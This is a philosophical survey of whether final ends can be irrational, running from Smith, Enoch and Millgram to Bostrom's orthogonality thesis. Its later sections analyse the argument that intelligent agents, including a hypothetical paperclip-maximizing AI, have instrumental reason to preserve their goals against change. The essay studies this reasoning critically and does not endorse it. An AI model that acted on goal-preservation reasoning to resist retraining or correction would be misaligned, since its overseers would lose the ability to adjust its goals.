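In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith claimed that people who reasoned well enough would all end up with the same final desires. He now thinks he failed to show this. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider and reject each other's premises. Shinger ends up with the desires of a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up with the desires of someone who thinks morality depends on principles people could agree to. We can't say which of them has made a mistake unless we already know what is worth wanting.

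Smith's new argument is that an ideal agent should do what she has most reason to do reliably, not by luck. If her reasons come only from her own desires, her success is fragile, because her later desires might clash with her present ones and other people might get in her way. Her success would be more secure if everyone wanted to help and not interfere. So Smith prefers a theory that requires all ideal agents to have these desires.

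A Humean can agree that an agent would be safer among people who desire not to interfere with her. But it is *their* desire that protects her, so why does she need to have it too? Smith can answer that a theory of reasons has to apply to everyone, so if it requires other people to leave her alone, it requires the same of her. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the correct theory of reasons should make anyone's success secure, since people's ends may simply conflict.

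### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch objects more generally to deriving ends from agency. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, he grants that the project is attractive because it promises to explain our reasons in an unproblematic way, but he doubts that it can explain why we should care about what agency involves. The rules of chess determine how a player may move her bishops, but they matter only to someone who has a reason to play.

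In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch imagines someone who says he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent but without the aims that agency supposedly requires. If we tell him that he isn't an agent unless he values humanity, he can ask why he should be an agent. A reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent would have to come from something other than agency.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because people act as agents in everything they do intentionally, including taking up chess or giving it up. Someone can stop playing chess while she considers whether it is worth playing, but she can't stop being an agent while she considers whether agency is worthwhile, because that involves asking for reasons and assessing them, which is what agents do. People can stop being agents by falling asleep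 or killing themselves. But even a person deciding whether to kill herself is still weighing reasons, so nobody can ask Enoch's question without being an agent.

This shows that a shmagent can't argue with us without becoming an agent, but it is less clear whether this gives him a reason to care about agency's standards. A prisoner whose guards won't let him leave a card game needn't care who wins. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues instead that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

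Ferrero's reply also relies on a thin idea of agency as the capacity to act on what one takes to be reasons and to ask for and give reasons. Caligula has this capacity. Ferrero deliberately leaves open whether any particular norms follow from it. A richer idea of agency will yield more ends, but it also makes it easier to ask why anyone should be that sort of agent.

This is a problem for Smith because his special desires belong only to *ideal* agents, and asking a question requires being an agent but not an ideal one. Smith can say that steps 1 and 2 explain why the desires of our ideal counterparts matter to us. But a Humean can reject those steps, or accept them and keep Hume's less demanding idea of a good agent.

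In *A Defence of a Rationalist Conception of Practical Reason*, Yehezkel (2017) argues that reason can approve or reject ends. Someone can want ice cream without intending to eat it, and he thinks this is possible only because reason has this power, even for someone with only one desire. He doesn't try to identify any ends that a rational person must have. Even if he is right, we still need to know on what grounds reason can reject an end.

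### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about ends themselves. A doctor deliberates about how to heal his patients, not whether to. Aristotle's view is less like Hume's than it sounds, because the Greek phrase for "what contributes to ends" can cover the parts of an end as well as the means to it. A good first course, for example, contributes to a good dinner by being part of it.

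Suppose Ruth, a forty-year-old tax lawyer, has saved enough money to leave her job. She wants to do something useful with the rest of her working life, and wants this for its own sake, but has no idea what to do. She can't yet look for means to this end because she hasn't decided what would count as useful work for her.

Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people in Ruth's position do deliberate about their ends. David Wiggins made a similar point in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976). Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday usually starts with a very vague description and then has to work out what would satisfy it.

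Henry Richardson developed this into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). To specify an end is to add relevant details, such as what, where, how or for whom, so that anything that meets the new description also meets the old one. Ruth might specify useful work as teaching, and then specify teaching as helping adults in her own town learn to read. Richardson thinks a specification is good if it fits with the person's other ends and convictions. Ruth's fits because she wants to live near her father and is angry that people who can't read so often get cheated.

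Ruth started with a desire to do useful work and has gained a new final desire, to teach these people. Teaching them is the useful work she wants to do, rather than a means to it. But her reasoning gives no grounds for criticizing the desire she started with, and Caligula could use the same method to decide exactly which sort of suffering he wants to cause.

Specifying an end can lead someone to revise it when it turns out not to fit with their other ends. In his 1991 dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Millgram argues that learning what the objects of our desires really are can reveal incompatibilities that rationally require us to revise those desires. Ruth, for instance, has always wanted to be in charge of something, but she may find that if she runs a reading center she will spend all her time raising money and never teach. She then has to revise her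 plans, though she could still want both to be in charge and to teach without being irrational. A Humean can accept all of this. Williams already counted deciding what would make an evening entertaining as deliberation from a person's existing motives.

One might object that Ruth could specify her end badly. If she decided that alphabetizing other people's spice jars was the most useful thing she could do, her friends would think she had made a mistake. A Humean can agree, because Ruth wants to be useful and hardly anyone needs this done. But if she wanted to alphabetize spice jars whether or not it was useful, the Humean could say she was mistaken only by finding a conflict with her other desires.

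### Ends that require other ends

In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz pointed out that some ends, which he called "maieutic" (from the Greek word for midwifery), can be met only by acquiring other ends. For example, someone who sets out to find a career succeeds only when she has settled on one and made it her aim.

Ruth also has an end of this kind if she wants to have work she cares about. Suppose she takes up teaching for this reason and gradually comes to care whether her students learn to read. Their learning to read is now something she wants for its own sake. If she wanted it only so that she could have work she cared about, she wouldn't yet have such work.

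Means-end reasoning can give a person a new final end. Humeans should be able to accept this, and Yehezkel lists Schmidtz among the Hume-inspired writers who think reason does more than find means to ends we already have. But the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the person will acquire the new end. Ruth can't decide in an afternoon to care about her students the way she can decide to apply for a teaching job.

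Schmidtz's account also allows some criticism of ends. If Ruth finds after two years that teaching doesn't interest her, it hasn't given her what she wanted from having a career, and she has a reason to look for something else. But this only criticizes how well teaching serves another of her ends. As Parfit says, the effects of having a desire don't show whether its object is worth wanting. If model trains would absorb Ruth just as completely, they would serve that other end just as well. The grass counter already has something to do that he cares about, so by this standard he has chosen well.

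### Learning what is worth wanting

Suppose Ruth is eventually put in charge of the reading center. She has wanted this sort of position for its own sake for years, but she finds it dull. Meanwhile, an evening class she agreed to cover for a colleague turns out to be the best part of her week. She concludes that being in charge isn't worth wanting for its own sake and that teaching is.

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argues that people learn from experience what is worth wanting. He treats pleasure as a guide to what is desirable, much as sight is a guide to what is there. His dissertation also discusses how love and friendship can rationally change our ends. For example, Ruth might come to care about a student's custody case because she and the student have become friends.

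Millgram supports this view with an argument about desiring at will. If desires gave us reasons without needing any grounds, he thinks, we could rationally want anything at will. Suppose a pill could make Ruth want to be in charge again. She knows the pill would be the only source of the desire, and she still sees nothing good about being in charge. She would think it crazy to act on whatever the pill produced. Millgram thinks a desire is partly something a person treats as a basis for action, so the pill wouldn't give her a real desire. He concludes that desires need grounds outside themselves.

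Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, replies that if the pill produced a real desire, Ruth would have a reason to act on it, and if it produced something else, the pill failed. Even if every possible pill failed, this would show only that pills can't produce desires. Shemmer thinks people could choose their desires directly and rationally, guided by what they already care about, just as they choose their actions.

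A Humean could also say that Ruth learned facts about herself, namely that being in charge bores her and teaching doesn't. If she had wanted to be in charge because she expected to enjoy it, she would have corrected a belief about means. But since she wanted it for its own sake, her boredom may simply have put her off, as learning where tripe comes from might put someone off tripe. To say that she made a mistake in wanting it, Millgram has to treat her boredom as evidence that being in charge isn't desirable.

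It may also be unclear whether her desire to teach is new. Williams could say that a disposition to enjoy teaching was always part of her motivational set. But if every disposition to come to care about something counts as an existing motive, hardly any new desire could be a counterexample to his view. Externalists, who deny that reasoning must start from a person's existing motives, can say that she discovered a reason that didn't depend on them.

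Of the three accounts of deliberation, only Millgram's lets Ruth find evidence against a final desire without appealing to her other ends. This depends on his view that there are facts about what is desirable, which she can discover by paying attention to what she enjoys. Even if he is right, his method doesn't help the grass counter's critics. The man in Rawls's original example enjoys only counting grass, so his experience suggests that he should go on counting.

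## Whether intelligence limits an agent's final goals

Rawls's grass counter is intelligent enough to earn his living by solving hard mathematical problems, yet he still wants to count grass. Perhaps he would stop wanting to if he were much more intelligent. People who study artificial intelligence have argued about this because they want to know what a machine far cleverer than any human might try to do. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

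Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He says "more or less" because a few combinations don't work. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

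Having a goal can require less than having a final desire in the sense discussed so far. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. Quinn's man with the radios would also have a goal in this sense. Someone who thinks that desiring a thing involves seeing some good in it could accept the thesis about goals and still doubt that these machines desire anything.

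### Three separate claims

It is easy to mistake the thesis for Hume's view applied to machines. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets it beside Hume's line about reason being the slave of the passions, and infers that an artificial agent will use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. We need to separate three claims:

1. An intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal.
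2. The intelligent agents that people actually build are likely to have strange final goals.
3. No final goal is irrational.

Bostrom's thesis that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal doesn't depend on whether final desires can be irrational. He illustrates this with Parfit's example of a man who prefers agony on a Tuesday to slight pain on any other day. Suppose Parfit is right that this preference is irrational. The man could still be a superb planner. He could compare surgeons, predict how long he will take to recover, and persuade the hospital to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, because his thesis requires only that the man could be intelligent.

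The third claim follows from the first only if we add a further premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the view that taking suitable means to one's ends is the whole of practical rationality. If that view were true, and an agent could take suitable means perfectly whatever its ends were, no end could make the agent irrational. But Parfit rejects that view, and the orthogonality thesis gives him no reason to accept it.

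The second claim depends on how people build machines. Bostrom points out that a machine may be able to have a goal that is hard to give it. But he thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and says that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the difficulty of giving machines the goals we want as a separate premise, and thinks it is unclear how hard that will be.

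### Whether the thesis needs Hume

Bostrom draws on Hume's argument about what can move people to act, but not on Hume's separate argument about what can be contrary to reason. If beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, a machine could learn every fact, including any facts about value, and still want only paperclips.

But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation, for any of three reasons:

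- A machine's desire for paperclips might be strong enough to outweigh whatever motivation its beliefs produce.
- A machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the sort of beliefs that motivate.
- A machine's mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs or desires.

In the first case, the machine might keep making paperclips even though it believes it ought to stop. Most philosophers would call that irrational, as they would someone who smokes against his own judgment, but the machine could still run its factories perfectly.

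### Armstrong's defense

Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. But he keeps some logically impossible goals. A machine could try to disprove a basic rule of logic by looking for a contradiction in classical logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

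His argument for the remaining goals goes roughly like this:

1. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward that the machine gets for achieving it.
2. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is the best possible pursuer of whatever reward we give it. So in theory, great intelligence can serve any measurable goal.
3. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But we can imagine an agent with powers like AIXI's designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal.
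4. If the design succeeds, that machine is a possible intelligent agent with the goal, even though its designer is impossible.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that for some goal every such attempt would fail, even by a human society with a million years and vast resources, and that no kind of training or evolution could produce the machine either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, but he adds that they all follow from the claim that no such machine can exist, so they aren't separate evidence against it. A critic who is sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon the goal will accept them all.

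Armstrong also says that his critic must deny that a highly motivated human society could achieve the goal. Suppose a powerful being threatens to destroy us unless we fill a valley with paperclips. We would probably manage it, with great ingenuity, but we would want the paperclips only to stay alive. The example shows that intelligent agents can pursue a pointless aim, but it doesn't show that they could want it for its own sake.

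His better argument draws on the range of things people have wanted. Humans include saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants", and he thinks that if we could build a machine as intelligent as a human, we could probably give it any goal that some human has had. For machines we could build, he claims only that high intelligence would constrain their goals very little, and he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis.

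### Would a cleverer agent know better?

AIXI never asks whether its reward is worth having. Some people think that a mind millions of times cleverer than the best mathematician would ask this, and would see that some things aren't worth doing. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some things are worth pursuing for their own sake and others aren't, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which are which.
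3. Once it knew, its desire for what is worth pursuing would override its other desires.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent wouldn't go on making paperclips for their own sake.

Humeans reject the first premise, that desires answer to independent facts about value. Those who accept it often defend the second premise by comparing value with mathematics. A machine that could take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody can observe such truths, so a machine that can reason its way to them should be able to reason its way to truths about value. It would be odd if it could think well about everything except what to do. We wouldn't expect a superintelligent machine to be like a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution but reasons well about everything else.

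The comparison isn't very close, because someone who says that a bachelor is married contradicts himself, while the Tuesday man and Gibbard's Caligula do not. If better reasoning mostly makes an agent's attitudes more coherent, it could lead two agents to different ends because they started with different attitudes, as Smith came to fear. Parfit also described the Tuesday man as well informed and clear about what he was doing, so it is hard to see what he would learn by being more intelligent.

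The scientist's mistake will also cause him trouble eventually, for instance when he has to predict which bacteria will survive a drug. But if a machine is wrong about the worth of paperclips, that mistake will never leave it with fewer paperclips. Learning to plan better therefore needn't correct this mistake, even if it corrects nearly all the machine's others.

A critic could answer that seeing what is worth wanting is part of being intelligent. In that case, a machine that makes paperclips for their own sake isn't fully intelligent, but it could still have all the planning skill Bostrom was talking about.

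The third premise is about motivation. Archer's psychopath is sure he has a reason to stop torturing animals but has no desire to. If such a person is possible, a machine could presumably be like him. Critics reply that people do overcome strong feelings, such as disgust, once they conclude that those feelings are a poor guide. But people who do this may already care about being guided by good reasons, and a machine might not.

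The argument works only if all three premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, should give all three together only about a 50% chance. Even a 50% chance would make the orthogonality thesis less obvious than many of its supporters think, though it would not refute it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, criticizes the thesis without relying on facts about what is worth wanting. An agent in the real world has far more possible actions, with far more consequences, than it could ever examine. It has to ignore nearly all of them, and deciding which to ignore is a version of the frame problem. Animals manage this partly through their likes and dislikes. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to work out what poison would do to it. Heylighen argues that an intelligence without such values would face a search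 that no physical computer could complete. He thinks the thesis doesn't apply to large language models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the writing they learn from.

This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could run the world if all it had was a rule for counting paperclips. But a machine could have a rich sense of what is relevant and use it to make paperclips. An embezzler, for example, needs much the same sense of what people notice and care about as an honest accountant. Human writing also includes the thoughts of cruel people, so learning from it doesn't settle which values a machine will act on. Heylighen's argument seems to bear mainly on the second claim, because machines that learn from us may be less likely to have a goal like counting sand.

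### Keeping the goals one has

Bostrom also thinks that intelligent agents will usually try to keep their final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent them from changing. This reasoning applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will often change its instrumental goals when it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones.

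*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maker that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it usually keeps the goal of making them.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a stronger version of the argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximizing some quantity will never choose to change that aim. This claim is too strong. Suppose a more powerful machine kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, then by its own present standard the paperclip maker should obey. Bostrom gives other exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or it might already have a final goal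 of becoming compassionate. Some people who don't much like children decide to have one, and expect to love the child for its own sake once it arrives.

### Cups now, paperclips next year

*Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a superintelligent agent whose terminal goal is to make cups. The agent knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to making paperclips, and its only choice is when to start a paperclip factory. According to the post, an intelligent agent would start now because it knows what it will want, but someone who believes the orthogonality thesis should say that the agent will wait because paperclips don't matter to it yet. The post concludes that intelligence can conflict with a terminal goal, and that the thesis is therefore wrong.

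The answer depends on what the agent wants now. If it wants cups until New Year and paperclips afterward, it should have the factory ready in time. As one reader of the post points out, this is a single, unchanging goal with dates in it. If the agent wants only cups, and its goal will simply change at New Year, it has no reason to start the factory or to stop anyone else from starting it. If it could prevent the change, it would have Bostrom's reason to do so.

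The author's intuition resembles Sobel's principle that the reasons we will have later give us reasons now. That principle may be true, but it doesn't follow from skill at planning. An agent could predict its future wants perfectly and not care about them, as the Tuesday man does on Monday. Even if this indifference made the agent irrational, the orthogonality thesis would still be true.

Another commenter says that terminal goals that change over time are irrational, and that arbitrarily changeable goals are incompatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But the theory's four conditions govern how an agent's preferences fit together at one time. An agent can satisfy all four in December, when it prefers cups, and again in January, when it prefers paperclips.

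The change could cost the agent money. In December it might pay a pound to swap a paperclip for a cup, and in January another pound to swap back. But parents who give away a pram, then decide to have a third child and buy another, have also paid for a change of mind, and we don't usually think they were irrational to change it.

### Giving up a goal on purpose

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can deliberately give up a goal without violating means-end rationality. While the agent has the goal, it can take all the means to it. Afterward it no longer has the goal, so it isn't required to take any. They conclude that Bostrom and others are wrong to think that means-end rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

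A critic in the online discussion of the paper tests this with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press it, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. The critic says Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to press it to get one.

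Southan and his coauthors anticipate this objection and reply that means-end rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal if they will no longer have that goal when they fail. The critic answers that the fault is in not taking a necessary means to a goal, whether or not the person later fails at the goal while still having it.

*An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out Broome's version of the means-end requirement, which supports the critic. It applies to what a person intends and believes at a single time, and covers only means that she believes won't come about unless she intends them at that time. If Marian still intends on the first day to have a blue wall, she breaks the requirement that day, whatever she wants on the second day, because she knows that pressing the button is necessary and up to her.

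But she could also have met the requirement by giving up the goal immediately. If she looks at the wall on the first afternoon and decides that she doesn't care what color it is, she never has the goal while rejecting the means to it. Southan, Ward and Semler are therefore right about people who abandon a goal, but not about people who keep it for now and knowingly arrange to lose it.

Some goals also give people no reason to protect them. In another of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake when someone offers it to her, but she abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. Most people who look forward to cake want it only if they will still feel like it, so they wouldn't take a pill tonight to make sure they want it tomorrow. Marian's goal is different if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she keeps caring about it.

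Bostrom may not need to show that abandoning a goal is irrational, because he mainly wants to predict what agents will do. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips today, but the second will also change its goal to making cakes. A machine that counts only today's paperclips will be indifferent, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make will choose the first. In the same discussion, Southan says that the argument isn't a prediction about what agents will do, and that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. So the argument doesn't seem to refute Bostrom's prediction for machines that count future paperclips.

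Southan and his coauthors set aside ends-rationality, their term for choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. If final desires can be irrational, ends-rationality may sometimes require an agent to give up a goal that it has an instrumental reason to keep. Suppose that on Monday someone offers the Tuesday man a pill that will make him care equally about all his future pains. If he takes it, he will choose the slightly painful operation on Wednesday over agony on Tuesday. He now cares more about avoiding the Wednesday pain, so his present preferences give him a reason to refuse the pill, even though those preferences are irrational if Parfit is right.
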